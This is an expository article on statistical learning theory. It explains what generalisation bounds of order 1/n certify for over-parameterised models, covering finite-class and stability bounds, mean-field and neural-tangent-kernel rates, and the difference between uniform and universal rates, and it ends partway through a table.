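# What a generalisation bound of order 1/n certifies about an over-parameterised model

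## What a generalisation bound says and where 1/n comes from

In machine learning, a program derives a prediction rule from examples, and the rule's users care mainly about how it performs on new inputs. A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit, under stated assumptions, on how badly the rule can do on new inputs, or on how much worse it can do there than on the examples. These bounds are part of statistical learning theory, which took its classical form in work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1974 and by Leslie Valiant in 1984. Many of its theorems give bounds of the form C/n, where n is the number of training examples and C does not depend on n. Mathematicians write this as O(1/n), or "of order 1/n". The notation omits the value of C, which may be 3 or 11 million.

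Some of these theorems cover models with far more adjustable parameters than examples, most notably large neural networks. A 1/n bound for such a model is striking because the textbook view was long that a model flexible enough to fit its examples perfectly would usually predict poorly. How useful the bound is depends on the size of C and on which quantity the theorem limits.

### One classifier and its errors

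A mail filter checks which of 20 listed words occur in a message and then labels the message junk or not junk. To train it, someone labels n = 1,000 messages by hand, and a learning program picks a rule that agrees with those labels as well as possible. The loss is 1 for each wrong label and 0 for each right one. The rule's training error is its average loss on those 1,000 messages. Its population risk is its expected loss on a new message from the same source, which is the fraction of such messages it would get wrong in the long run. Nobody can observe the population risk directly. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the training error. A filter that mislabels 2% of the training messages and would mislabel 5% of all future ones has a gap of three percentage points.

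Excess risk is the difference between a rule's population risk and that of the best rule it is compared with. Suppose the people who marked the messages made random mistakes on one message in ten. No rule can then predict the marks with less than 10% error, so a filter with a population risk of 12% has an excess risk of two percentage points. Excess risk depends on which rules are included in the comparison. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained network with the best of all possible predictors and attributes the excess risk to three causes. The network class may contain nothing as good as that predictor, the network is trained on a finite sample instead of the whole population, and training may stop short of the best fit to the sample. Generalisation bounds address the second cause.

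All of this assumes that the training and future messages are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same fixed distribution. For a rule that someone wrote before collecting any mail, the training error is then a fair estimate of the population risk, just as the share of heads in many tosses is a fair estimate of a coin's bias.

This no longer holds when a learning program picks its rule after looking at the sample. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares the situation to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the centre by luck and be chosen, and that shot will overstate the archer's skill. The training error of the chosen rule understates its risk for the same reason, so any useful bound has to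 account for the selection.

A bound also has to allow for unrepresentative samples. A fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row, and a thousand messages can all happen to be easy ones. The theorems therefore hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where the confidence parameter δ is the permitted probability of a sample so unrepresentative that the bound fails. Seldin calls δ a "confidence budget". He also stresses that the randomness lies in the sample, which the usual way of writing the formulas hides. The risk of any given rule is a fixed number, and with probability at least 1 − δ the training error does not fall too far below it. Someone who has drawn a bad sample cannot tell that it is bad from the sample itself.

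### Over-parameterisation is spare capacity

Suppose the learning program may only choose rules of the form "call it junk if any of these words appears", for some subset of the 20 words. There are 2^20 such rules, about 1.05 million. A more flexible filter could store a table with one freely chosen entry for each of the 2^20 combinations of present and absent words. The 1,000 training messages determine at most 1,000 entries. Every way of filling the remaining entries, more than 1,047,000 of them, fits the training set equally well, so two tables that fit it equally well can disagree on every combination missing from it.

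The table is over-parameterised in the sense that, relative to n, it has enough capacity for many versions of it to agree on the training set but differ on new data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) defines over-parameterisation formally for a class of rules and a finite collection of distributions, each of which some rule in the class predicts perfectly. The setting is over-parameterised at sample size n if no learning algorithm can bring the risk below a chosen level α with probability at least 1 − β when the distribution and the sample are both drawn at random. This means that n examples leave too many candidate rules for any algorithm to choose well among them without further assumptions.

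The more familiar definition, more parameters than examples, is only a rough proxy. Gastpar and colleagues point out that a stack of purely linear layers computes exactly the same functions as a single linear layer, although the stack may have many times the parameters. A parameter count can also understate a model's flexibility. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a rule that labels a number x by the sign of sin(ax). Its only parameter is a, yet for any number of suitably placed points, each possible labelling has a value of a that produces it, because a fast enough wave can change sign between any of the points. And a model with a great many parameters may still behave simply. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson describes a polynomial of very high degree, with a penalty that grows with the power of x, that returns a straight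 line when given points on that line.

Large neural networks usually are over-parameterised on any of these definitions, and can even fit labels that somebody has assigned at random.

### The simplest 1/n bound

The shortest derivation of a 1/n rate assumes a finite class H of rules and a learning program that returns a rule with no training errors. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) credits this result to Valiant, and Zhao gives a three-step proof.

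If a fixed rule has population risk above ε, it labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it labels all n correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). For example, a rule that errs on 5% of mail labels 100 messages all correctly about 0.6% of the time.

The learning program selects its rule after seeing the sample, so the bound must cover every bad rule in H, meaning every rule with risk above ε. The program can select a bad rule only if at least one of them makes no errors on the sample. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. H contains at most |H| bad rules, and each makes no errors on the sample with probability at most e^(−εn), so the probability that any of them does so is at most |H|e^(−εn).

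Finally, set this chance equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H with zero training error satisfies

population risk ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For the mail filter with 2^20 rules, ln|H| is 13.9, and at δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0. A rule that makes no mistakes on 1,000 messages thus has a risk of at most 1.7%, and doubling the sample halves this bound.

The bound depends on the logarithms of the class size |H| and the confidence parameter δ. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million therefore adds only 10.8 to the numerator. The class size contributes about 14 when |H| is one million, but about 693,000 when |H| is 2 raised to the power of a million.

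Zhao assumes that some rule in H predicts every label correctly, a condition called realisability. The proof does not use this assumption, so it covers any rule that fits the sample perfectly, wherever the labels came from. Realisability only ensures that such a rule exists however large n grows. Without it, a small class will soon have no rule that fits the whole sample. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, use the same count of surviving rules, |H|(1 − ε)^n, and recall the classical result that, in the realisable case, the worst-case rate cannot in general be better than 1/n.

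### Noise and the slower rate

When the best rule in the class still makes mistakes on the sample, survival is no longer the test, and the question becomes how far an observed error rate can stray from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality answers it for averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1. For a single rule chosen in advance, the population risk exceeds the training error by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) or more with probability at most δ. The union bound over H works as before, and gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every rule in H at once,

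generalisation gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The numerator has not changed, but it now sits under a square root, and halving the bound takes four times the data. For the mail filter the limit on the gap is 9.2 percentage points, where the zero-error formula put the whole risk below 1.7%. (Zhao's version controls deviations in both directions, which replaces |H| by 2|H| and hardly moves the number.)

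The difference comes from how much an error rate fluctuates. If a rule errs with probability p, its error rate on n examples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 60,000, this is 0.16 percentage points at p = 0.2 and 0.013 at p = 0.001. For p near 1/n, the fluctuation is of order 1/n. Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on p, so it has to cover the worst case, p = 1/2, where the standard deviation is largest.

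Seldin shows how the two rates join up. His starting point is an inequality in terms of relative entropy, a measure of how surprising a training error q would be if the risk were p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this quantity is at most ln(1/δ)/n for a fixed rule. A looser but more readable consequence is

p ≤ q + √(2q ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n.

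If q is zero, the middle term vanishes and a 1/n term remains. If q stays at 20% as n grows, the middle term eventually dominates the 1/n term and the rate is 1/√n. Between these cases, the bound improves gradually as the training error falls. A union bound over a class H adds ln|H| to each ln(1/δ), as before.

A better proof cannot remove the slow rate entirely. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) sets out the classical limits for classes of finite VC dimension, a measure of capacity that replaces ln|H| for infinite classes. To come within ε of the best rule, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε in the realisable case and to 1/ε² in general, and matching lower bounds show that neither figure can be improved by more than a constant factor. The general case requires 1/ε² because a learner facing noisy labels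 may have to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. These limits describe the worst case, so faster rates may be possible on easier problems.

### What the formulas give for 60,000 examples

If n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and 5,000 bits suffice to specify any rule in the class, the class has at most 2^5,000 rules, and ln|H| is at most 5,000 × ln 2, or about 3,466. A model with zero training error then has a risk of at most 3,469/60,000, about 5.8%. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between training error and population risk to about 17 percentage points. The table compares Hoeffding's limit on the population risk with the relative-entropy limit, solved numerically, for several training errors.

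| Training error | Risk limit from Hoeffding | Risk limit from relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.0% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 18.0% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 22.0% | 15.9% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 35.5% |

The 5.6% in the first row is what the survival argument gives if (1 − ε)^n is not replaced by the slightly larger e^(−εn). By the last row, the sharper inequality has almost no advantage.

A network with one million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, gives a class of 2^16,000,000 members. Then ln|H| is about 11.1 million, and the first formula gives an upper limit of about 185 on the error rate, which cannot exceed 1. This bound is correct and of order 1/n, but it is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than guessing. With two equally common labels, guessing is wrong half the time. The 5,000-bit bound falls below that error rate at about 7,000 examples, and the network's bound does so at about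 22 million.

Any bound that only counts rules must fail in this way for an over-parameterised model. A class that can fit every possible labelling of n points with two labels contains at least 2^n rules, so ln|H| is at least n ln 2. Dividing by n leaves at least ln 2, so the first formula cannot give less than ln 2, or 69%, at any sample size. A useful 1/n bound for an over-parameterised model must therefore depend on something other than the number of rules the model can express.

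Another option is to divide δ unevenly among the rules. Each rule h gets a share π(h) of δ, where the shares sum to at most 1, and the survival argument uses a separate threshold for each rule. The term ln|H| becomes ln(1/π(h)), so rules with larger shares get tighter bounds. Seldin develops the Hoeffding form of this and stresses its one condition, that the shares be fixed before anyone sees the sample. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* gives the zero-error form for rules written as computer programs, with shares that depend on program length. A learner then doesn't have to settle on 5,000 bits in advance. If it finds a program of that length, the bound is 5.81%, compared with 5.78% if it had fixed the length beforehand.

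Under this scheme, the bound depends on the length of a description of the one model that training produced, in a code chosen beforehand. Wilson uses this to explain how a network with millions of parameters can have a meaningful bound, because the size of its compressed file replaces its parameter count. If those million 16-bit parameters could be compressed to 5,000 bits, the 5,000-bit bound would apply, however many other networks the architecture could express. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the same approach to a probability distribution over models.

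### Four quantities that may be of order 1/n

Two theorems that both promise "a 1/n rate" may limit different things, and the differences are large.

The expected gap is the average of the generalisation gap over all possible training samples. Since the gap has a sign, positive and negative values can cancel. For a rule fixed in advance, the expected gap is zero at every n, although the training error will differ from the risk on any particular sample. A 1/n limit on the expected gap is thus compatible with typical deviations of order 1/√n between training error and risk on a single sample. Zhao defines the gap as an absolute value, so its values cannot cancel and a limit on its average is a stronger statement.

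Squaring also removes the sign, but it changes the scale. The expected squared gap of a fixed rule with risk p is p(1 − p)/n, which is of order 1/n without any learning theory. The typical gap is the square root of that. With n = 60,000 and a constant of 1, a 1/n limit on the squared gap allows a typical gap of 0.41 percentage points, while the same limit on the gap itself would allow 0.0017 percentage points. A reader who overlooks the word "squared" will therefore misjudge the guarantee by a factor of 245.

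The survival argument gives a 1/n limit on the population risk. This limit is the most useful of the four to someone who wants to rely on the model, because it concerns only the error rate on new inputs. It can persist as n grows only if almost error-free prediction is possible. Some theorems limit only the average of the risk over training samples. Risk is never negative, so if that average is at most C/n, Markov's inequality implies that the risk for a single training sample exceeds C/(δn) with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.05 this bound is 20 times C/n, whereas the survival argument reaches the same confidence by adding 3 to the numerator.

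Excess risk can fall at the rate 1/n even when the labels are noisy and the population risk cannot fall below 10%. This usually requires a Bernstein condition, which limits how much the difference in loss between a rule and the best rule can vary, in terms of the rule's excess risk. As a rule approaches the best one, the two disagree on fewer examples, most of the noise affects both equally and cancels in the comparison, and a modest sample is enough to distinguish them. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) states the condition with an exponent α between 0 and 1. For a single population, the excess risk is then at most of order (b/n)^(1/(2−α)), where b is a constant of the problem. The rate is 1/√n when α = 0, which amounts to no condition, n^(−2/3) when α = 1/2, and 1/n when α = 1. Jiao and colleagues likewise say that fast rates for neural networks need suitable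 conditions on variance and complexity, which a plain comparison of training error with risk across the whole class does not use.

A model that fits its sample perfectly can have a large gap even when its excess risk is close to zero, because its training error is zero and its gap therefore equals its population risk. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) analyses a learner that shows this, and the same construction works for the mail filter. Suppose every message carries a long random serial number. The filter memorises the mark for each serial number in the training set, including wrong marks, and for any other message takes a majority vote among the training messages with the same words. Its training error is zero unless two serial numbers coincide. New messages almost never match a memorised serial number, so the filter almost always uses the majority vote, which with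 enough data is as good as any rule can be. If one mark in ten is wrong at random, the excess risk tends to zero and the gap tends to 10% as the training set grows. A bound of C/n could therefore hold for this filter's excess risk but not for its gap.

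## A 1/n bound for very wide networks, read clause by clause

*Mean-field Analysis of Generalization Errors* (Aminian, Cohen and Szpruch, 2023) proved bounds of order 1/n for neural networks with an infinitely wide hidden layer. The proof relies on how little the trained network changes when one training example changes, rather than on counting the functions such a network can express. The bounds hold at every n and do not contain the number of neurons. They limit the expected gap and the expected squared gap, and these two limits have very different consequences for a single trained network.

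### A wide network as a distribution over neurons

A network with one hidden layer feeds its input x to r neurons. Neuron i combines the input with weights w_i, applies a fixed activation function φ, and scales the result by an output weight a_i. The prediction is the average over the neurons:

f(x) = (1/r) Σ a_i φ(w_i · x).

Swapping two neurons doesn't change this average, so the prediction depends only on the distribution m of the weights θ = (a, w) across neurons. As r grows, m can approach a continuous distribution, and training becomes a search for a good distribution instead of a good value for each weight. Theorists call this the mean-field picture.

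The network's prediction is linear in the distribution m, even though it depends on any single weight in a complicated way. An equal mixture of two distributions, for example, gives the average of the two networks' predictions. A loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error, is therefore also convex in m, so the search over m has no bad local minima.

In the theorem, training selects the distribution m that minimises

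training error + (σ²/2β²) · KL(m‖π).

The prior π is a distribution over weight settings, fixed before anyone sees the data, and σ controls its spread. KL(m‖π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the general form of the relative entropy used above. It is zero when m equals π and grows as m concentrates on settings that are rare under π. The parameter β sets the influence of the training error relative to the prior. At small β the neurons stay close to the prior whatever the data, and at large β the training error dominates.

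Exactly one distribution minimises this objective. Its density at θ is the prior density times an exponential factor, which is small for neurons that would raise the training error and large for neurons that would lower it. The exponent is proportional to 2β²/σ². (A Bayesian posterior has the same form, and has its own 1/n theory with the learning coefficient λ as the constant.)

The objective is also linked to a practical algorithm, noisy gradient descent with weight decay, which Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020) study in *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks*. At each step the algorithm moves every weight slightly downhill on the loss, shrinks it towards zero and adds Gaussian noise. For an infinitely wide network and vanishingly small steps, it minimises the squared training loss plus λ times the KL divergence from the initial distribution of the weights.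 This λ is a setting of the algorithm, unrelated to the learning coefficient. It corresponds to σ²/2β², so a large β means little noise and little decay.

### What happens when one example changes

Let Z₁, …, Z_n be the training examples and Z̃ a fresh one. We train one network on the original sample and a second on the sample with Z̃ in place of Z₁, then measure the loss of both on Z̃. The first network was not trained on Z̃, so its expected loss there is the expected population risk. The second was, and because the examples are i.i.d., its expected loss there equals the expected training error. The expected gap is the difference between these two expected losses, which is the average amount by which training on an example lowers the loss on that example.

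Each example has weight 1/n in the training error, so the swap changes the objective by an amount of order 1/n. If the objective had a flat bottom, its minimiser could still jump a long way in response. The KL term prevents this by curving the objective. A change of order 1/n in the training error changes the exponent in the formula for m by order β²/(σ²n), and the density of neurons changes in proportion. One complication is that the formula for m contains m itself, so the change feeds back. Aminian and colleagues use the convexity of the loss to show that this feedback can only damp the change. The result is

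|expected gap| ≤ cβ²/n,

where c does not depend on n.

The conditions are fairly mild for a theorem about neural networks. The loss must be convex and smooth and grow at most quadratically, as squared error does. The activation may grow at most linearly, which allows ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero), tanh and the sigmoid. E‖Z‖⁸ must be finite, where Z = (x, y) is an input together with its label. The prior must make large weights extremely rare. The labels may be noisy, and no network has to fit them well.

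This style of argument is called algorithmic stability, and Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, trace it to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974. An algorithm is uniformly γ-stable if replacing any one example, in any training set, changes the loss on any input by at most γ. The mean-field theorem establishes only an averaged version of this property. It allows unbounded data, so a single extreme outlier can shift the network a long way.

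### The expected gap and the gap of one trained network

Aminian and colleagues compute the expected gap exactly in a small example, estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance σ² from n draws under squared error. The expected gap is 2σ²/n. The plain sample average has the same expected gap, and its behaviour on a single sample is also easy to compute. With σ² = 1 and n = 10⁶, the expected gap is 0.000002, while the standard deviation of the gap from one sample to another is √(2/n), or 0.0014, about 700 times as much. Nearly all of this variation arises because the sample's spread around its own average may be slightly larger or smaller than the population's spread. These deviations cancel in the expectation.

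Only the bound on the squared gap limits the gap of a single trained network. In short form it reads

E[gap²] ≤ cβ²/n,

and Markov's inequality turns it into a statement about a single training run:

P(|gap| > ε) ≤ cβ²/(nε²).

If cβ² = 1 and n = 10⁶, the expected gap is at most 10⁻⁶. At these values, 99% confidence requires the right-hand side to equal 0.01, which gives ε = 0.01. The bound on the trained network's gap is therefore 10,000 times larger than the bound on the expected gap. Reducing it to 10⁻⁶ at the same confidence would take 10¹⁴ examples. Higher confidence also requires a larger ε. With 10⁶ examples, if the bound may fail for only one in a million training sets, ε rises to 1, which guarantees nothing for a loss between 0 and 1.

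The short form hides a term that explains the slower rate. In full, the limit on the expected squared gap is

(1/n) · (4K + 2√(KA) + A/n),

where K is essentially the mean squared loss and A grows as β⁴. The three terms are of order 1/n, β²/n and β⁴/n². If β is at least 1 and β² at most n, a multiple of β²/n covers all of them. As β approaches zero, however, β²/n vanishes and 4K/n remains.

No change to the proof can remove the 1/√n term. At β = 0 the network is the prior, a predictor fixed in advance, so its expected generalisation gap is zero, but its gap on a single training set is still of order 1/√n. This sampling error is small only if the loss hardly varies from example to example.

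The same two contributions appear in the general theory. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) shows that a uniformly γ-stable algorithm with a loss between 0 and 1 has an expected squared gap of order γ² + 1/n, and that this bound is tight. When γ is of order 1/n, the stability term is of order 1/n², so almost all of the bound comes from sampling error.

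Better bounds exist for a single run, at the price of stronger assumptions. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, call it a notable weakness of most stability bounds that they hold only in expectation. Their own bound limits the gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, to the order of

γ ln(n) ln(n/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

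With γ = 1/n, n = 10⁶, δ = 0.01 and both hidden constants set to 1, the terms are 0.00025 and 0.0021. The dependence on δ is now logarithmic, so lowering δ to 10⁻⁶ raises the second term only to 0.0037. Because of that term, the rate for one run is still 1/√n. The result also requires uniform stability and a bounded loss, and the mean-field theorem guarantees neither.

Liu and Lu proved that no argument from stability alone can improve on this rate. For every n and every γ up to 1, they construct a γ-stable algorithm, a distribution and a loss bounded by 1 such that, with probability at least 3/64,

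gap ≥ γ/4 + 1/(32√n).

The population in the construction is a huge number of equally likely vectors, half of them twice as long as the rest. The algorithm must predict each vector, but it makes only a tiny guess in the direction it encountered in training. These guesses help slightly on the training data but not, on average, on new data, which yields the term in γ. The other term comes from chance, because a sample of n vectors quite often has an excess of short ones of order √n, and short vectors incur less loss. At n = 10⁶ this second term is 0.00003, well below the 0.01 from Markov's inequality but about 30 times the limit of 10⁻⁶ on the expected gap. The lower bound concerns a worst case, so a particular stable algorithm on a particular distribution may do better.

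### A small gap does not imply a small risk

When β is near zero, the bound on the network's expected gap is very small, but the network has learned almost nothing, so its training error and risk are equally high. Accurate predictions require a lower training error, which in this objective means raising β, and that weakens the bound on the gap.

Aminian and colleagues work out the trade-off under an extra assumption, that some distribution m̄ of neurons fits the training set perfectly. The trained network minimises the objective, so its value there is no higher than that of m̄, which consists of the KL term alone. The training error is therefore at most D/β², where D = σ²KL(m̄‖π)/2. Adding the limit on the gap gives

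expected risk ≤ cβ²/n + D/β².

The table shows the two parts for n = 10⁶ with c and D both equal to 1.

| β² | Limit on expected gap | Limit on training error | Limit on expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1.000001 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

The best choice is β² = √(Dn/c), so β should grow as n^(1/4). The bound on the expected risk is then 2√(cD/n), of order 1/√n. For a single network, Markov's inequality at 99% confidence multiplies the 0.002 in the table by 100, giving a bound of 0.2. The squared version does not restore the faster rate either. With β of order n^(1/6), the expected squared risk is of order n^(−2/3), which corresponds to a typical risk of order n^(−1/3).

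The survival argument for a finite class gave a stronger result, a 1/n bound on the risk itself whenever the training error is zero. Here a perfect fit exists, but the penalty keeps the trained network from reaching it, and moving closer to it reduces stability. Aminian and colleagues note that the 1/√n rate matches what Nitanda and colleagues had found for specific cases by other methods.

Even this rate depends on D staying bounded as n grows, and on c not growing with β, which the calculation assumes. If the labels contain noise, D cannot stay bounded, because no predictor can bring the population risk below some positive level, whereas 2√(cD/n) would fall to zero for any fixed D. D must therefore grow at least in proportion to n. A wide network may well be able to fit noisy labels perfectly, but it must move further from its prior as n grows, and the bound on the risk stops improving.

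### The size of the constant

So far c has been 1 for convenience. The theorem gives an explicit expression for it, and the limit on the expected gap is

(1/n) · (2β²/σ²) · c₀ · E[(1 + ‖Z‖²)⁴].

The last factor depends only on the data. If each example consists of 100 numbers standardised to mean zero and variance one, ‖Z‖² averages 100, so the factor is at least 101⁴, or about 10⁸.

The factor c₀ depends on the loss, the activation and the prior. Aminian and colleagues do not evaluate it for networks, though they remark that this would take only moderate effort. It is at least 6.36 times the square of a number that measures how much the loss can change when the neurons change. With the estimates in their proof, this number is at least 48, so c₀ is at least 14,600. Even with 2β²/σ² = 1, the limit on the expected gap would fall below 1 only with more than 1.5 trillion examples. When labels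 have unit size, a network that always predicts zero has a squared error of about 1, so a limit above that level is of no use.

Part of this is an artefact of the units. Suppose the activation is ReLU and the loss is squared error. If every input and label is divided by ten and β² is made 100 times as large, training produces exactly the same neurons as before, with predictions scaled down by ten and the loss by 100. The data factor falls to about 16. After conversion back to the original units, the required sample is at least 2.3 billion, about 650 times smaller, for what is in effect the same network. A constant that changes this much with the units cannot be a close estimate of the actual gap.

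The proof is designed to establish the rate, and its estimates are loose at each step. In the example of the normal mean, by comparison, the constant 2σ² is exact. Aminian and colleagues point out that stronger assumptions about the loss and activation would lower the power of ‖Z‖ required in the theorem. The theorem is still correct and its bound holds for all n, but at n = 60,000 the bound on the expected gap in the standardised example is some number above 25 million.

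### Depth, exact minimisation and ordinary training

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. The mean-field description works because neurons in a single layer are interchangeable and contribute separately to the output. In a deeper network, a neuron's contribution depends on the layers before and after it, and Aminian and colleagues leave that case to future work. A follow-up paper, *Generalization Error of Graph Neural Networks in the Mean-field Regime* (Aminian, He and colleagues, 2024), extends the approach to networks that process graphs.

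The bound also assumes that training reaches the exact minimiser, an idealisation that has some support. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) reviews results showing that noisy gradient training of a two-layer network can find the global optimum as the width tends to infinity. For deep networks, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) analyses a similar noisy process with a quadratic penalty on the weights and derives bounds on the expected loss. But real networks have finite width, and their training stops after finitely many steps. If the loss of the actual network differs from that of the exact minimiser by up to η on each input, its generalisation gap can differ by up to 2η. At n = 10⁶, an optimisation error of 0.001 would be much larger than a 1/n term unless the term's constant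 was in the thousands.

Ordinary gradient descent adds no noise, so it has no counterpart to the spreading effect of the KL term. Noisy gradient descent comes closer but still falls outside the theorem's conditions. For networks, the theorem requires a prior whose penalty grows faster than the eighth power of the weights, but the weight decay that Chen and colleagues analyse, like that used in practice, grows only as the square. The 1/n bound therefore applies to an objective that hardly anyone minimises, though this requirement may be a limitation of the proof and not of the method.

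### Rates for networks trained by gradient descent

Another line of work starts from the training algorithm. If the average over neurons is multiplied by an extra factor of √r, gradient descent on a very wide network barely changes any individual weight, and the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The linear approximation is a kernel method, a classical type of predictor with well-understood rates, and the task is to show that the network achieves the same rates.

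Li, Guo and Lei (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, obtain a 1/n rate for deep networks in this way. They assume that the kernel separates the two classes with a margin, meaning that it classifies every example correctly by at least a fixed amount. The bound on the excess risk of a network with L layers is then of order L⁶/(n · margin²), up to logarithmic factors. Earlier results either had a rate of 1/√n or required smooth activations and grew exponentially with depth. The new bound still grows quickly with depth. With ten layers and a margin of 0.1, the expression is 10⁸/n, so it falls below 1 only after 100 million examples, even if the unstated constant is 1. The margin also depends on the unknown data distribution, so it isn't known beforehand.

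Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* that deep ReLU networks trained for regression by full or stochastic gradient descent have excess risk of order n^(−2s/(2s+κ)). Here s measures the smoothness of the function to be learned, and κ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the capacity of the kernel. With κ = 1, the rate is 1/√n for s = 1/2 and n^(−2/3) for s = 1. It approaches 1/n only when the function is very smooth or the capacity is very small. These rates are minimax-optimal, so no method can improve on them across the whole class of problems.

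The bound holds only for extremely wide networks. One error term in the proof is the difference between the network and its linear approximation, which shrinks as the inverse cube root of the width. Reducing it to n^(−2/3) takes at least n² neurons per layer, or 10¹² for a million examples, before counting factors for depth and training time. Zhou and colleagues rightly present this as progress, because previous work on deep regression networks needed a width exponential in the number of layers, but it is still far wider than any network in use. The proof also requires the weights to stay near their starting values, which Chen and colleagues observe does not match practice.

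Dropping the assumption of extreme width can lead to a much slower rate. In *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, Nguwi and Privault (2026) analyse stochastic gradient training of two-layer networks and give constants that a user can compute before training. If the n examples used to calculate the average loss are independent of the training data, that average typically differs from the risk by order 1/√n, as it does for an ordinary test set. Without independence, the rate is n^(−1/(d_in+d_out)), where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, the exponent is −1/794. At n = 60,000 the rate factor is 0.986, and halving it would require 2⁷⁹⁴ times as much data.

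The table sets these results side by side. In the first three rows β is either constant or, for the risk, tuned to n.

| Result | Network and training | Quantity limited | Order in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aminian and colleagues | One infinitely wide layer, exact minimiser | Expected gap | 1/n |
| Aminian and colleagues | Same | Gap of one network at fixed confidence | 1/√n |
| Aminian and colleagues | Same, with a perfect fit available at bounded cost | Expected risk | 1/√n |
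| Li and colleagues | Deep and very wide, gradient descent, classes separable with a margin | Excess risk | 1/n, up to logarithms |
| Zhou and colleagues | Deep and very wide, full or stochastic gradient descent | Excess risk | n^(−2s/(2s+κ)) |
| Nguwi and Privault | Two layers, stochastic gradient descent | Gap on data not independent of training | n^(−1/(d_in+d_out)) |

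## Rates whose constant depends on the unknown distribution

The 1/n bound that Li and colleagues proved for deep networks contains a margin that depends on the unknown data distribution. In many theorems, the constant C has a similar dependence, which is easy to miss but can be detected from the order of the theorem's clauses.

### One constant for all distributions, or one for each

Take a class of rules, a learning algorithm and noiseless labels, meaning the realisable case of the first section. Let R_n be the population risk averaged over training samples of size n. The algorithm has a uniform rate of 1/n if

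there is a C such that, for every distribution and every n, R_n ≤ C/n.

It has a universal rate of 1/n if

for every distribution there is a C such that, for every n, R_n ≤ C/n.

A uniform rate has the same constant C for every distribution, so a theorist can in principle calculate C before anyone collects data. In a universal rate, C can depend on the distribution, and may be 3 for one person's mail and 11 million for another's. Every uniform rate is also a universal rate, but a universal rate need not be uniform.

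The classical uniform theory measures a class by its VC dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can produce every labelling of that set, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Threshold rules, which label a number 1 if it is at least t, have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0. The mail filter that looks for any of a chosen set of words has VC dimension 20. It shatters a set of 20 messages that each contain a different one of the listed words, because some choice of words produces each labelling. The table filter has VC dimension 2^20, and the class of rules sign(sin(ax)) has infinite VC dimension.

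For noiseless labels, the best worst-case expected risk that any algorithm can achieve is of order min(d/n, 1), where d is the VC dimension of the class. To see why it cannot be lower, suppose the class shatters d inputs, of which d − 1 have probability 1/n each and the last has the remaining probability. A sample of size n misses each of the d − 1 inputs with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. If the labels are set by fair coin flips, the sample gives no information about the labels it missed, so the learner gets half of them wrong on average. Its expected risk is therefore at least about 0.18(d − 1)/n. For the 20-word filter and 1,000 messages, this lower bound is 0.35%.

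For the table filter with 1,000 messages the minimum is 1, so the uniform theory gives no guarantee. The same holds for any model whose VC dimension exceeds n, which includes most over-parameterised models. One alternative is to let C depend on the rule to be learned but not on the distribution of inputs. Bousquet and colleagues trace this intermediate approach to Benedek and Itai, who showed that it works exactly for classes that are a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. The description-length bound from the first section is of this kind, because the learner can compute its constant from the rule it has found, which it cannot do for a universal rate.

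### A learner that memorises

Suppose there are k possible inputs, all equally likely, each with a fixed label. The learner stores the labels it has seen and guesses the rest. A new input is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/k)^n, and averaged over all labellings the guess is wrong half the time, so the average error is

½(1 − 1/k)^n.

For every k, the error falls exponentially in n, much faster than 1/n. The table shows the error at n = 1,000 and the smallest C for which C/n is never below the error at any n. That C is close to k/(2e), because n times the error peaks near n = k.

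| Number of inputs k | Error at n = 1,000 | Smallest C | C/n at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002% | 18 | 1.8% |
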